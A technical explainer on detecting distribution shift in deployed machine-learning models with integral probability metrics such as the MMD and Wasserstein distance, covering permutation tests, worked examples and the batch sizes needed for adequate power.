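# Detecting distribution shift at deployment with integral probability metrics, and the batch sizes this takes

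## How a batch of deployed inputs is tested against reference data

Distribution shift detection checks whether the inputs a deployed machine-learning model receives still resemble those for which its developers built and validated it. Usually, an operator collects a batch of recent inputs, measures its distance from a set of reference inputs, and raises an alarm if the distance is larger than chance would explain. Many of the distances used are integral probability metrics, such as the maximum mean discrepancy and the Wasserstein distance. This approach does not require correct answers for the new inputs, but it may require more inputs than an operator can collect in the time available.

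Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, studied a chest X-ray classifier that recognises 14 findings. They stepped through an archive of 239,235 images from Trillium Health Partners, a three-site hospital system in Mississauga, Ontario, as if the model were in service. The images began to change in March 2020, when COVID-19 produced hazy patches in both lungs, a pattern that had been uncommon, and fewer patients came in with other diseases. The researchers had labels, meaning the correct findings for each image, which a program had extracted from the radiologists' reports. A hospital that runs such a model live may have none, because a diagnosis can arrive weeks or months after the image and radiologists' time for labelling is expensive. A program that extracts labels from reports may also go wrong when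 the patients change.

The classifier returns its 14 numbers even for unfamiliar images. It has no category for a new disease and may well classify a diseased lung as normal. Even with labels, the change was easy to miss. Kore and colleagues tracked the AUROC, the probability that the model ranks a random image with a given finding above a random image without it. Averaged over the findings, the AUROC stayed roughly level through the first wave, while a test on the images and the model's outputs detected the change with some delay. A level AUROC could also mean that the shift did little harm, which is a separate question from whether the inputs changed.

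Reference data are inputs known to come from the conditions the model was built or validated for. A batch, which some papers call a window, is the set of deployed inputs that the operator tests together. A distribution shift is a difference between the distributions of the deployed inputs and the reference data. For the COVID-19 experiment, Kore and colleagues drew 500 images from one 30-day period as reference data and 500 from a later period as the batch, leaving 30 days between the periods. The reference data therefore came from later dates as the batches did, which is probably why the test also detected a shift when the first wave ended.

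Covariate shift is a change in the distribution of inputs x while p(y|x), the relation of the correct label y to the input, stays the same. DataEval's *Distribution Shift*, a guide to a software library for checking datasets, gives the example of a vehicle detector trained on clear daytime pictures and then used in heavy fog. Label shift is a change in the proportions of the labels, p(y), while p(x|y), the distribution of inputs belonging to each label, stays the same. *A Prospective Observational Study to Investigate Performance of a Chest X-ray Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Support Tool Across 12 U.S. Hospitals* describes something close to label shift. A COVID-19 model went live in November 2020, and 20.4% of the X-rays in the first week came from infected patients. Between January and March 2021 the share was 4.8%, although the two counts selected images slightly differently. The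 relation p(y|x) can also change while the distribution of inputs stays the same, and no test on inputs alone can detect that.

### From inputs to an alarm

The operator first converts each input into features, a shorter list of numbers, because distances between very long lists are a poor measure of similarity. Even a greyscale image of 200 by 200 pixels consists of 40,000 numbers. Kore and colleagues combined 512 numbers from an autoencoder, a network trained to compress an image and rebuild it, with the classifier's 14 outputs. Seldon's *Drift Detection*, the documentation of another monitoring library, warns that a feature extractor fitted on the reference data itself may overfit, making the test oversensitive to any new data. The usual remedy is to fit the extractor on a separate set from the same source.

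The next step is to measure the distance between the two sets of features as a single number, using an integral probability metric. This is the largest difference, across a chosen class of functions, between a function's average values under the two distributions. In the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), that class is determined by a kernel, which measures the similarity between inputs.

The distance between the batch and the reference data needs a threshold, because two random samples from the same source will never be identical. The null hypothesis is that there is no shift, which Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, write as p(x) = q(x), where p is the distribution of the reference data and q that of the deployed inputs. The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a distance at least as large as the one observed. The operator fixes a threshold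 in advance, commonly 0.05, and raises an alarm when the p-value is at or below it. This threshold is also the intended false alarm rate, the probability that the test reports a shift when there is none. That rate is for a single test, so an operator who tests every week has a higher chance of getting at least one false alarm. Kore and colleagues suggest using an alarm to trigger the expensive step of collecting labels and measuring the model's performance again.

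Power is the probability that a test detects a shift of a given kind and size. The same test can have very different power against different shifts. Koch, Baumgartner and Berens (2024), in *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*, simulated shifts in a collection of 130,486 retinal photographs. One of their tests trains a neural network to tell the two sets of images apart and checks, on fresh images, whether it does better than chance. After training on 1,000 images from each set, and with batches of 500, this test detected a shift in image quality in every trial, but a shift in the patients' sex in only 4% of trials, about the rate false alarms alone would produce. With batches of 10, the detection rate for image quality fell to 14%.

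### The permutation test

For most distances there is no convenient formula for how large they get by chance, and the answer varies with the data. A permutation test gets round this by using the data at hand to find out. Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, applied one to the MMD, with 200 reference X-rays and a batch of 200:

1. Compute the distance between the two groups as they stand.
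2. Pool all 400 images, deal them at random into two new groups of 200, and compute the distance between the new groups.
3. Repeat the second step many times, in this case 999.
4. Count the reshuffles that gave a distance at least as large as the original one, and compute

p-value = (1 + number of reshuffles at least as extreme) / (1 + number of reshuffles).

If there is no shift, the labels "batch" and "reference" are arbitrary, so the original distance should be typical of the distances obtained by reshuffling. A shift tends to make the original distance larger than most of the others, because reshuffling mixes unlike images that the original grouping kept apart. With 999 reshuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 0.001, and the test raises an alarm at the 0.05 threshold when at most 49 reshuffles give a distance at least as large as the original.

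The 1s in the formula count the original grouping as one of the possible arrangements. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, complained that work in genomics often left them out, which allows a p-value of exactly zero. They calculated the effect of this omission in the closely related case of simulated data. With m simulations and a threshold α, the true false alarm rate becomes (⌊mα⌋ + 1)/(m + 1), where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. For 20 simulations and a threshold of 0.05, the rate is 2/21, or 9.5%, nearly double the intended rate. For 1,000 simulations, it is 5.1%. The error is therefore small in a single test with many reshuffles, but serious when the threshold is very strict, as it must be when someone runs thousands of tests at once.

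Guille-Escuret, Rodriguez and colleagues (2022), in *CADet*, give a short argument for the corrected formula. Without a shift, the original distance and the m reshuffled ones all follow the same distribution, so the original is equally likely to hold any of the m + 1 ranks. The chance that j or fewer reshuffled distances exceed it is then (j + 1)/(m + 1). However, reshuffles of one dataset are not independent draws, and for this reason Hemerik and Goeman (2014), in *Exact testing with random permutations*, regard the proof by Phipson and Smyth as incomplete and supply another. Their proof relies on the full set of reshuffles forming a group in the mathematical sense, meaning that every reshuffle can be undone and two in succession are equivalent to a single reshuffle in the set. Under this condition, the false alarm rate stays at or below the threshold for any number of random reshuffles.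 Some analysts have used only "balanced" reshuffles, in which each new sample takes half its members from each of the old ones. These do not form a mathematical group, and the resulting tests raise too many false alarms.

The guarantee also assumes that, without a shift, the inputs are independent draws from one distribution. Several X-rays of the same patient in one batch would violate this, since they resemble each other more than they resemble the rest, and reshuffling would scatter them. The whole pipeline is therefore worth testing on data known to be unshifted. Badea and colleagues had a particular reason to do this, because they had fitted their features on the same pool of reference images from which they drew the 200. In 30 trials on unshifted images, each of their tests raised one or two alarms. That is compatible with a false alarm rate of 5%, but 30 trials cannot establish it,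 since the 95% confidence interval for two alarms in 30 trials is 0.8% to 22%. Koch and colleagues also found false alarm rates close to the chosen level for all their tests.

### How small a batch can be

The permutation test does not require a large batch. With four deployed inputs and four reference inputs, there are 70 ways to split the eight items into two groups of four, so an operator can try every split instead of sampling them at random. Most distances, including the MMD, stay the same when the two groups are swapped. Each split therefore has a mirror image with the same distance, and the 70 splits give at most 35 different values. Even if the original split has the largest distance, its mirror image ties with it, so the p-value can be no lower than 2/70, or about 0.029.

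With four deployed inputs and four reference inputs, the smallest possible p-value is 2/70, or 0.029. This is below 0.05, so an alarm is possible, but only when the original split gives the largest of the 35 different distances, because the second largest gives a p-value of 4/70, or 0.057. The actual false alarm rate is therefore 2.9%, lower than the 5% the operator asked for. With three inputs in each group, there are 20 splits and 10 different distances, so the smallest p-value is 0.1 and a test at the 0.05 threshold can never raise an alarm, however much the deployed inputs differ from the reference data. Drawing more random reshuffles does not lower the smallest p-value in either case. Of 999 reshuffles of the eight inputs, about 29 would reproduce the original split or swap its two groups, so the p-value would still be about 0.03.

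Additional reference data lower the smallest p-value the test can produce. With one deployed input and 99 reference inputs, there are 100 possible splits, one for each item that could stand alone. Because the groups differ in size, swapping them never produces another of these splits, and the p-value can be as low as 1/100. The test amounts to ranking all 100 items by their distance from the other 99 and raising an alarm if the deployed input is among the five most distant. Without a shift, this happens in the intended 5% of cases, assuming no ties. Rabanser and colleagues note that with a single example the problem reduces to anomaly detection, and this ranking is a simple form of it.

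A test on a tiny batch can therefore be valid, with a controlled false alarm rate, but it has little power. Unless the shift moves the deployed inputs well outside the usual range, a batch of one or four will seldom be the most extreme of the possible arrangements, so the test will usually miss the shift. Similarly, Phipson and Smyth note that, with the correct formula, the only drawback of using few reshuffles is lower power.

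### Batch tests and out-of-distribution detection

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection scores single inputs by how unlike the reference data they are. It needs no batch and can flag an input before anyone acts on the model's answer, but it detects different changes than a batch test does.

A system that screens retinal photographs for diabetic eye disease might be validated on patients from many hospitals, then used at a clinic where most patients are from one ethnic group. Each photograph from the clinic resembles some in the reference data, and Koch and colleagues conclude that outlier detectors are unsuitable for such a shift. Only the proportions have changed, and these can't be measured from a single input. The change can matter a good deal, because in their data the model's sensitivity, the share of patients needing referral whom it identified, ranged from 0.50 to 0.79 between ethnic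 groups.

Rabanser and colleagues accidentally found a milder example in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits whose training and test sets were supposed to be interchangeable. Their tests detected a shift between the two sets, part of which they traced to the digit 6. The sixes lean slightly to the right in the training set and are more open and centred in the test set. Comparing the two groups of sixes gave a p-value of 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰. A person would hardly notice the difference, and it did not harm the classifier, but it was clear statistically because there were so many digits.

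A batch test can also miss a single corrupted image, or a handful. An integral probability metric compares averages, and each image in a batch of 500 contributes only 1/500 of the batch's average, so the distance can stay within its normal range. DataEval recommends out-of-distribution detection alongside batch tests for this reason. When Rabanser and colleagues altered only a tenth of the inputs in a batch, they found the shift hard to detect and suggested that outlier detection might suit that case better.

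Guille-Escuret and colleagues first used the MMD to test sets of 3 to 20 images, with good results on several kinds of unusual image. They then turned to scoring single inputs, because they thought it unrealistic to expect a set of images that all come from the same distribution. The test's requirement is less strict, because a batch of mostly ordinary images with a few foreign ones is still a sample from a distribution that differs from the reference distribution, so the null hypothesis is still false. However, mixing in ordinary images reduces the test's power, which is already limited in a batch of 20.

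A detector can also combine the methods by using each input's score as the feature for a batch test. One of DataEval's detectors measures how far each input lies from its nearest neighbours in the reference data, then compares the batch's distances with those usual among reference inputs. It can then raise an alarm when every score rises slightly, even if the rise is too small to flag any one input. This would suit the vehicle detector in gradually thickening fog. It would probably do little for the retinal clinic, where each photograph still lies about as close to its neighbours as before.

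## Integral probability metrics and how they are estimated

The averages that an integral probability metric compares can come from any function f that turns an input into a number, such as the mean brightness of an X-ray. If f has different averages over the reference distribution P and the distribution Q of deployed inputs, the distributions differ. Equal averages prove little, since the images could have the same brightness and different contrast. The metric therefore takes the largest difference over a whole class F of functions:

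D_F(P, Q) = sup over f in F of |E_P f − E_Q f|.

Here E_P f is the average of f under P, and sup, the supremum, is the smallest number that none of the differences exceeds. Alfred Müller introduced the name "integral probability metric" in 1997, using "integral" because an average over a distribution is an integral. Earlier work called the same distances probability metrics with a ζ-structure.

A witness function is one whose average differs between P and Q, and for the best witness in the class this difference equals the metric. The best witness's values show which inputs are more common in one distribution than in the other, so an operator who gets an alarm can look first at the deployed inputs where those values are most extreme.

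The function class must be limited, because scaling up a function can make the difference between its averages arbitrarily large. If the averages of f differ by 0.1, those of 100f differ by 10. Sriperumbudur, Fukumizu and colleagues (2009) show in *On Integral Probability Metrics, φ-Divergences and Binary Classification* that if every measurable function is allowed, the metric is 0 for identical distributions and infinite for all others, so it cannot measure how far apart two distributions are. A class can also be too small. If it contains only f(x) = x, the metric compares only means, so it is zero between the values {0, 3} and {1, 2}, which both have mean 1.5.

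### The main members of the family

The total variation distance allows every function with values between 0 and 1. The best witness is 1 wherever P gives more probability than Q and 0 elsewhere, so the distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q assign to the same event. For discrete distributions, it equals half the sum of |p − q| over all values. Some authors let the functions range from −1 to 1, which doubles every distance.

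The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) distance uses only step functions of a single variable that equal 1 up to some point t and 0 beyond it. The average of such a function is the share of values at or below t, which is the cumulative distribution function at t. The KS distance is therefore the largest vertical gap between the cumulative distribution functions of the two distributions. It depends only on the order of the values, so taking the logarithm of every measurement does not change it.

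The Wasserstein-1 distance allows functions with arbitrarily large values, provided that they are 1-Lipschitz, meaning that they change by no more than 1 per unit of distance between inputs. It also equals the least average distance that probability mass must move to turn P into Q. Moving a piece of mass by a distance d changes the value of a 1-Lipschitz function there by at most d, so the difference between the function's averages under P and Q cannot exceed the average distance moved. The Kantorovich–Rubinstein theorem shows that the largest such difference equals the least average distance.

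In one dimension the cheapest way to move the mass never makes two pieces cross. With n reference values and n batch values, it is enough to sort both lists and pair them in order:

W₁ = (1/n) Σ |x₍ᵢ₎ − y₍ᵢ₎|,

where x₍ᵢ₎ and y₍ᵢ₎ are the i-th smallest values. For samples of unequal size, Sriperumbudur, Fukumizu and colleagues (2012), in *On the empirical estimation of integral probability metrics*, give the general form, the area between the two cumulative curves. The KS distance is the largest gap between the same curves.

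The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) uses functions built from a kernel. The Gaussian kernel, k(x, y) = exp(−|x − y|²/2σ²), equals 1 when x and y coincide and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a rate that depends on the width σ. With z fixed, k(z, x) is a bump centred on z. The class consists of the weighted sums of such bumps, f(x) = Σᵢ aᵢ k(zᵢ, x), and their limits, whose norm is at most 1. The squared norm of a weighted sum is Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢaⱼ k(zᵢ, zⱼ). A function that takes very large values, or changes sharply between nearby points, needs large weights, so its norm is large.

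This choice makes the best witness easy to find. Let μ_P be the average of the bumps centred on inputs drawn from P, and μ_Q the same for Q. The average of f under P is the inner product of f with μ_P, so the difference in averages is the inner product of f with μ_P − μ_Q. Among functions of norm 1, the one pointing in the direction of μ_P − μ_Q gives the largest difference, which equals the length of μ_P − μ_Q. Estimating the witness from data requires no search. *A Witness Two-Sample Test* (Kübler, Jitkrittum and colleagues, 2021) describes it as an average of kernel evaluations on a set of points. Apart from a scaling factor, its value at x is the average similarity of x to the reference inputs minus its average similarity to the batch.

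Multiplying out the squared length of μ_P − μ_Q gives

MMD² = E k(X, X′) + E k(Y, Y′) − 2 E k(X, Y),

where X and X′ are independent draws from P, and Y and Y′ from Q. The distance is large when inputs resemble others from their own distribution more than they resemble inputs from the other one. With m reference inputs x and n batch inputs y, the usual unbiased estimate is

1/(m(m − 1)) Σ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) + 1/(n(n − 1)) Σ k(yᵢ, yⱼ) − 2/(mn) Σ k(xᵢ, yⱼ).

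The third sum runs over all pairs, and the first two only over pairs with i ≠ j. This leaves out the comparison of each input with itself, which would inflate the estimate because k(x, x) is 1 whatever the data. The estimate is unbiased, meaning that it averages to the true squared MMD over many repeated samples. A single estimate can be negative, although a squared distance cannot, and the formula is undefined for a batch of one because n − 1 is zero. Keeping the self-comparisons and dividing by m² and n² instead gives a biased estimate that is never negative and works for any batch size.

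Replacing the kernel in the formula for MMD² with −|x − y| gives the energy distance, 2E|X − Y| − E|X − X′| − E|Y − Y′|. It has no width parameter to choose, but its value depends on the units of measurement.

### A four-point example

Suppose the reference values are {0, 1, 2, 3} and the batch is {1, 2, 3, 4}. Pairing the values in sorted order matches 0 with 1, 1 with 2 and so on, so the Wasserstein-1 distance is 1. The function f(x) = x is a witness that attains this distance, since it averages 1.5 on the reference and 2.5 on the batch. The KS distance is 0.25, since a quarter of the reference values and none of the batch values are at or below 0. The total variation distance is also 0.25, because the two sets share three of their four values.

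For the MMD, we use a Gaussian kernel of width 1. A common default is to set the width to the median distance between pairs, which is also 1 for these eight values. The values 1, 2 and 3 have the same weight in both sets and cancel, leaving a weight of 1/4 on 0 and −1/4 on 4. The squared MMD is therefore (1 + 1 − 2k(0, 4))/16, or 0.125, and the MMD is 0.353. This calculation treats the four values in each set as the whole distribution. If we treat them as samples from a larger distribution instead, the unbiased estimate of the squared MMD is −0.20. It is negative because the batch repeats three of the reference values exactly, while no value occurs twice within either set.

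A sensor with a slightly different calibration could easily lower every batch value by 0.01, to {0.99, 1.99, 2.99, 3.99}. Alternatively, a unit error could change only the last value of the original batch, recording the 4 as 4,000.

| Distance from {0, 1, 2, 3} | {1, 2, 3, 4} | All lowered by 0.01 | 4 recorded as 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wasserstein-1 | 1 | 0.99 | 1,000 |
| KS | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
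| Total variation | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 |
| MMD, Gaussian kernel of width 1 | 0.353 | 0.350 | 0.354 |
| Energy distance | 0.5 | 0.495 | 500 |

Lowering the batch by 0.01 moves its values slightly closer to the reference data but raises total variation to its maximum. The two sets no longer share any value, so a function equal to 1 at 0, 1, 2 and 3 and to 0 everywhere else separates them perfectly. The Wasserstein class excludes this function because it rises from 0 to 1 between 0.99 and 1, a slope of at least 100. The kernel class also excludes it, because such sharp changes would need a very large norm.

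The wrongly recorded value makes the Wasserstein-1 distance a thousand times larger, because its functions can grow without limit as the input moves away. One faulty record could therefore dominate a small batch. The MMD barely changes, because the Gaussian kernel's similarity between 0 and 4 is already close to zero, and replacing 4 with 4,000 can hardly lower it. The better choice depends on whether the operator wants one absurd value to raise an alarm. Sriperumbudur and colleagues also discuss an intermediate option, the Dudley metric, which limits the sum of a function's largest absolute value and its steepest slope to 1. In this example, the Dudley metric rises only from 0.33 to 0.50.

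### What the distances cost to compute

For a single feature, nearly all the computation for both the KS and the Wasserstein-1 distance is sorting, and a computer can sort millions of values in about a second. With many features there is no natural order to sort by, and computing Wasserstein-1 becomes an optimisation problem. Sriperumbudur and colleagues write it as a linear program whose unknowns are the values a₁, …, a_N of the witness at the N pooled inputs. The program maximises the difference between the average value on the reference inputs and the average on the batch, provided that no two values differ by more than the distance between their inputs. Checking this condition at the data points is enough, because any values that satisfy it there extend to a 1-Lipschitz function on the whole space.

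Tan, Shih and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels*, give running times for two samples of N inputs with d features each. Computing Wasserstein-1 takes time proportional to N³ + dN², and computing the MMD takes time proportional to dN². When N is large, doubling it makes Wasserstein-1 take about eight times as long and the MMD four times as long. A permutation test with B reshuffles multiplies either running time by B.

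The MMD takes less computation than that last factor suggests. Reshuffling changes which inputs count as batch, but not how similar any two inputs are, so a program can compute all the similarities once and store them in a table. With 500 reference inputs and a batch of 500, the table has a million numbers, and 999 reshuffles need about a billion additions, which take seconds. For Wasserstein-1, the distances between inputs also stay the same, but the program has to solve a new optimisation problem after every reshuffle.

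Computation time matters mainly to operators with very large batches, and several methods reduce it. Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, mention approximations to the MMD that take time proportional to N. Tan and colleagues object that averaging over single pairs of inputs, as the fastest of these does, gives a very noisy result. Their method splits the deployed inputs, the reference data and the model's training data into groups. They measure how far each training group lies from a reference group and from a deployed group, then use a paired t-test to check whether the average difference is zero. With 5,000 inputs in each set and groups of 100, an MMD needs 50 × 100² comparisons across samples instead of 5,000², which is one-fiftieth as many, and there are no reshuffles. The t-test needs a good number of groups, so this method doesn't help with a batch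 of 20, but any of these distances is quick to compute for a batch that small.

### Choosing the class of functions

If one class contains another, its metric is at least as large, both for the true distributions and for any pair of samples. A larger class can therefore pick up more of a real shift, but it also contains more functions that happen to fit the chance differences between two samples, so the alarm threshold has to rise. Enlarging the class improves a test only if the additional functions pick up more of the real shift than of the chance variation.

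The function class for total variation is too large to give a useful estimate from continuous data. Two samples, recorded precisely enough, almost never share a value. Sriperumbudur and colleagues point out that the distance between the samples is then always at its maximum, whatever the underlying distributions. Collecting more inputs does not bring the estimate closer to the true distance. In a permutation test, every reshuffle also gives the maximum and ties with the original distance, so the p-value is always 1 and the test never detects a shift.

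Depending on the kernel width, the MMD can behave much like total variation or like a comparison of means. At a width of 0.001, a Gaussian kernel treats inputs as similar only if they are practically identical. In the four-point example, lowering the batch by 0.01 doubles the MMD at this width from 0.354 to 0.707, much as it made total variation jump. At a width of 100, the kernel is almost flat over the range of the data, and the MMD is 0.010, very nearly the difference in means divided by the width. The MMD with a Gaussian kernel of any width is zero only when the distributions are identical, but at a width of 100 a change that leaves the mean alone contributes so little that chance variation would usually hide it. Choosing the width therefore means guessing the scale of the shift, and one remedy is to learn the kernel from data.

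The Wasserstein class has no width to set, but it depends on how distance between inputs is measured. If one feature is in metres and another in millimetres, the one in millimetres will dominate unless the operator rescales them. Estimates of the Wasserstein distance also lose accuracy much faster than those of the MMD as the number of features grows.

### Divergences and classifiers

Several popular measures of drift, including the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, the Hellinger distance and the chi-squared divergence, are φ-divergences rather than integral probability metrics. A φ-divergence averages a convex function φ of the ratio p/q between the two probabilities at each point. Unlike a φ-divergence, an integral probability metric over a class of smooth functions also depends on how far apart the points are. Sriperumbudur and colleagues prove that total variation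 is the only distance in both families, apart from trivial cases.

When two distributions have no values in common, the ratio is zero or infinite everywhere, and a φ-divergence does not reflect how far apart they are. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is the average of the Kullback–Leibler divergences of P and Q from an equal mixture of the two. In the four-point example it is 0.173, using natural logarithms, and it rises to its maximum of 0.693 when every batch value falls by 0.01. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is infinite in both cases.

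Monitoring software usually avoids this by first sorting the values into bins, but the result then depends on where the bins begin. Bins from 0 to 1, 1 to 2 and so on, each including its lower edge, put the lowered batch in the same bins as the reference data, so every divergence is zero. Shifting the edges by half a unit puts 0.99 in the same bin as 1, which restores the total variation distance of 0.25.

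A classifier trained to tell batch inputs from reference inputs is also closely related to a witness function. Let f(x) be 1 if the classifier assigns an input to the batch and 0 otherwise. If half of the inputs come from each source, its accuracy is

1/2 + (E_Q f − E_P f)/2,

so accuracy above one half is a difference in averages in another form. A classifier that is right 60% of the time has found a function whose averages differ by 0.2. The best possible classifier has an accuracy of (1 + total variation)/2, which is 62.5% for the original four-point batch and 100% for the lowered one. It achieves the 100% by memorising the decimals. That is why the classifier test of Koch and colleagues measures accuracy on fresh images.

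Sriperumbudur and colleagues extend the connection to every integral probability metric whose class contains −f whenever it contains f. They score the classifier by f(x) on reference inputs and −f(x) on batch inputs, rather than by counting correct answers, so confident answers count for more. The metric is the highest sum of the two average scores that functions in the class can reach. For the MMD, the resulting classifier is the Parzen window rule, which assigns an input to whichever group it resembles more on average. A classifier test therefore also involves a choice of function class, which depends on the type of classifier and its training. A neural network can represent differences that a fixed kernel would miss, but training it uses part of the data. Some tests for small batches avoid this by using a previously trained network as the witness.

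### Integral probability boundaries

An integral probability metric can also bound how much a quantity changes after a shift. For every function f in the class, E_Q f is at most E_P f + D_F(P, Q). This bound can be loose for rare events. If a model makes a serious error on 1% of reference inputs and the metric is 0.3, the bound allows errors on up to 31% of deployed inputs, even if no function in the class with such a low average under P could have an average that much higher under Q.

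*Integral Probability Boundaries* (Kulynych and Asoodeh, 2026) replaces the single number with a curve. The boundary g(α) is the largest average that any function in the class can have on deployed inputs when its average on reference inputs is at most α. When the class consists of all functions with values between 0 and 1, the curve shows the best trade-off achievable when classifying a single input as reference or deployed. Here α is the share of reference inputs wrongly classified as deployed, and g(α) is the share of deployed inputs correctly classified. The total variation distance is the greatest height of this curve above the diagonal.

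In one of their examples, a classifier is validated on three groups of people in proportions of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. After deployment the proportions are 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4, while accuracy within each group stays the same. The metric is 0.3, so if validation accuracy was 50%, deployed accuracy must be between 20% and 80%. The boundary narrows this range to between 29% and 71%. It helps more when validation accuracy is close to 0% or 100%. If validation accuracy was 98%, the metric guarantees a deployed accuracy of only 68%, while the boundary guarantees 92%. In the worst case, all the validation errors were in the third group and affected a fifth of its members. That group makes up 40% of people after deployment, so the deployed error rate is at most 8%.

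Kulynych and Asoodeh tested the method on Californian census records, comparing 75,763 real records with the same number of synthetic ones. They bounded the real share of each of 2,042 demographic groups using its share in the synthetic data. For rare groups, the lower bound from the metric was always vacuous, while the boundary gave informative ones. These bounds are estimates, because the method has to search for the best function, and if the search falls short, the bound may be too tight to be valid. In a second experiment, they compared a language model's outputs under different serving software. On one safety benchmark, the bounds on the rate at which the model complied with harmful requests stayed within 5 percentage points of the original rate, but they were loose after the model's weights were compressed.

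The boundaries offer no improvement for the Wasserstein-1 distance. Adding a constant to a 1-Lipschitz function keeps it 1-Lipschitz and leaves the difference in averages unchanged, so knowing the average on the reference data does not narrow the range. The boundaries do help with bounded functions and with the kernel classes behind the MMD. An alarm needs one number to compare with a threshold. Kulynych and Asoodeh recommend the boundaries for audits, where the size of a change in some rare outcome matters. An operator could use a boundary after an alarm to judge how far an error rate might have risen, although the census experiment had far more records than most deployed batches contain.

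## Why small batches hide a shift

The distance between two finite samples is above zero even without a shift, because an integral probability metric uses the function whose averages happen to differ most between the samples. A test can only detect a shift that raises the distance clearly above this noise, which is greatest when the batch is small.

For the MMD, the average noise has a simple formula. If n batch inputs and m reference inputs are independent draws from the same distribution, the biased estimate of the squared MMD averages

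(1/n + 1/m) × (E k(X, X) − E k(X, X′)),

where X and X′ are two independent draws. With a Gaussian kernel k(X, X) is 1, so the second factor lies between 0 and 1. The unbiased estimate leaves out this excess and averages zero. It still varies from batch to batch, however, so the alarm threshold has to be above zero for either estimate.

The sum 1/n + 1/m also appears in the simplest test, which compares the mean of a single feature in the batch with its mean in the reference data. If the feature has a standard deviation of 1, the difference between the two means has variance 1/n + 1/m. Collecting more reference data reduces only the second term. With a batch of 25, the standard deviation of the difference is 0.28 for 25 reference inputs, 0.22 for 100 and 0.20 for 1,000. Even a million reference inputs would leave it at 0.20, because the batch alone contributes that much. Doubling the batch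 to 50 would lower it to 0.14.

### How many inputs a test needs

Suppose that a shift raises the mean of this feature by δ standard deviations, that the reference set is very large, and that the operator watches only for increases. Without a shift, the batch mean exceeds the reference mean by more than 1.645/√n in 5% of batches, so this is the threshold for a 5% false alarm rate. With the shift, the difference between the means is centred on δ. It exceeds the threshold in 80% of batches if δ is 0.842/√n above the threshold. A power of 80% therefore requires δ = (1.645 + 0.842)/√n, which gives

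n ≈ 6.2/δ².

For a false alarm rate of 0.1%, 3.090 replaces 1.645 and the formula becomes n ≈ 15.5/δ². The table rounds only the final results, to the nearest whole number.

| Mean shift δ | Inputs needed at a 5% false alarm rate | Inputs needed at a 0.1% false alarm rate | Power of a batch of 10 at a 5% false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 15 | 94% |
| 0.5 | 25 | 62 | 47% |
| 0.2 | 155 | 386 | 16% |
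| 0.1 | 618 | 1,546 | 9% |

Halving the shift quadruples the batch size needed to detect it. Even a shift of 0.5 is sizable, since if the feature follows a normal distribution, 69% of the shifted inputs lie above the reference median instead of 50%. A batch of 10 still misses this shift more often than not. If the operator also wants to detect decreases, the required batch grows from 25 inputs to 31. If the reference set is only as large as the batch, each needs 50 inputs rather than 25.

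The results of Koch and colleagues on retinal photographs fit this pattern. Their classifier test detected a change in image quality at rates close to those of a test on the mean of a single feature that had moved by 0.18 standard deviations. That test would detect the shift in 99% of batches of 500 and 14% of batches of 10.

When a feature is normally distributed and only its mean changes, comparing means is the most powerful test. Every test with these error rates therefore needs at least 25 inputs, including the MMD and any neural network. A different feature may respond more strongly to the same shift, which would raise δ. Tests reported to work with four inputs need such a feature, because four inputs give 80% power only if δ is at least 1.24.

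All these figures assume a particular kind of shift. Gretton and colleagues show that without such an assumption no fixed batch size can guarantee detection. In a version of their example, a faulty camera system replays 100 stored images, all taken under reference conditions but not included in the reference data. The distribution has changed, since only 100 images can now occur. However, 63% of batches of 10 contain no repeated image, and these are no different from batches of 10 new images. A test with a 5% false alarm rate can therefore detect the fault in at most about 40% of batches.

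### Thresholds for the KS distance and the MMD

A test for any change in a feature, rather than a change in its mean, has to allow for chance differences of every kind. For the KS distance, Gretton and colleagues cite a classical result by Smirnov. Without a shift, the probability that the distance between a batch of size n and a reference set of size m exceeds x√(1/n + 1/m) is approximately 2exp(−2x²), for large samples and values of x in the range used for thresholds. This probability is 0.05 when x = 1.36, so with a very large reference set the threshold is about 1.36/√n. That is 0.19 for a batch of 50 and 0.43 for a batch of 10, though the exact threshold for a batch of 10 is slightly lower, about 0.41, because the formula assumes large samples.

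A mean shift of half a standard deviation in a normal feature produces a true KS distance of 0.20, just above the threshold for 50 inputs. A shift of a full standard deviation produces 0.38, which is below the threshold for 10. The KS test can still detect such a shift in some batches, because chance differences add to the true distance. The test needs more inputs than the comparison of means to detect a mean shift, but it can also detect changes that don't affect the mean, such as a wider spread.

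The noise of the MMD depends on the distribution of the inputs, so there is no equivalent of the 1.36. Gretton and colleagues instead derive a threshold that is valid for every distribution. With n inputs in each group and kernel values between 0 and K, the test raises an alarm when the biased estimate of the MMD reaches

√(2K/n) × (1 + √(2 ln(1/α))),

where α is the intended false alarm rate. For a Gaussian kernel and a rate of 5%, this is 4.88/√n, or 0.69 for two groups of 50.

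This threshold is far higher than necessary. For two groups of 50, the formula at the start of this section gives an average squared MMD of at most 0.04, which corresponds to an MMD of 0.2. With fewer than 12 inputs in each group, the threshold is above √2, the largest value the MMD can take with a Gaussian kernel, so the test can never raise an alarm. Gretton and colleagues call their bounds conservative and recommend estimating how the MMD varies when there is no shift. A permutation test is one way to do this. *A Martingale Kernel Two-Sample Test* (2025) avoids the reshuffling by modifying the MMD so that it follows a normal distribution when there is no shift. That result holds only as the samples become large, and the change slightly reduces the test's power, so it is of little help to an operator with a small batch.

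### Mixed batches

So far, every input in the batch has come from the shifted distribution. In a mixed batch, only a fraction ε of the inputs come from a shifted distribution R, and the rest still come from the reference distribution P. The deployed inputs then follow Q = (1 − ε)P + εR. For any function f,

E_P f − E_Q f = E_P f − (1 − ε)E_P f − ε E_R f = ε(E_P f − E_R f).

Every difference in averages shrinks by the same factor, so the largest one does too:

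D(P, (1 − ε)P + εR) = ε D(P, R).

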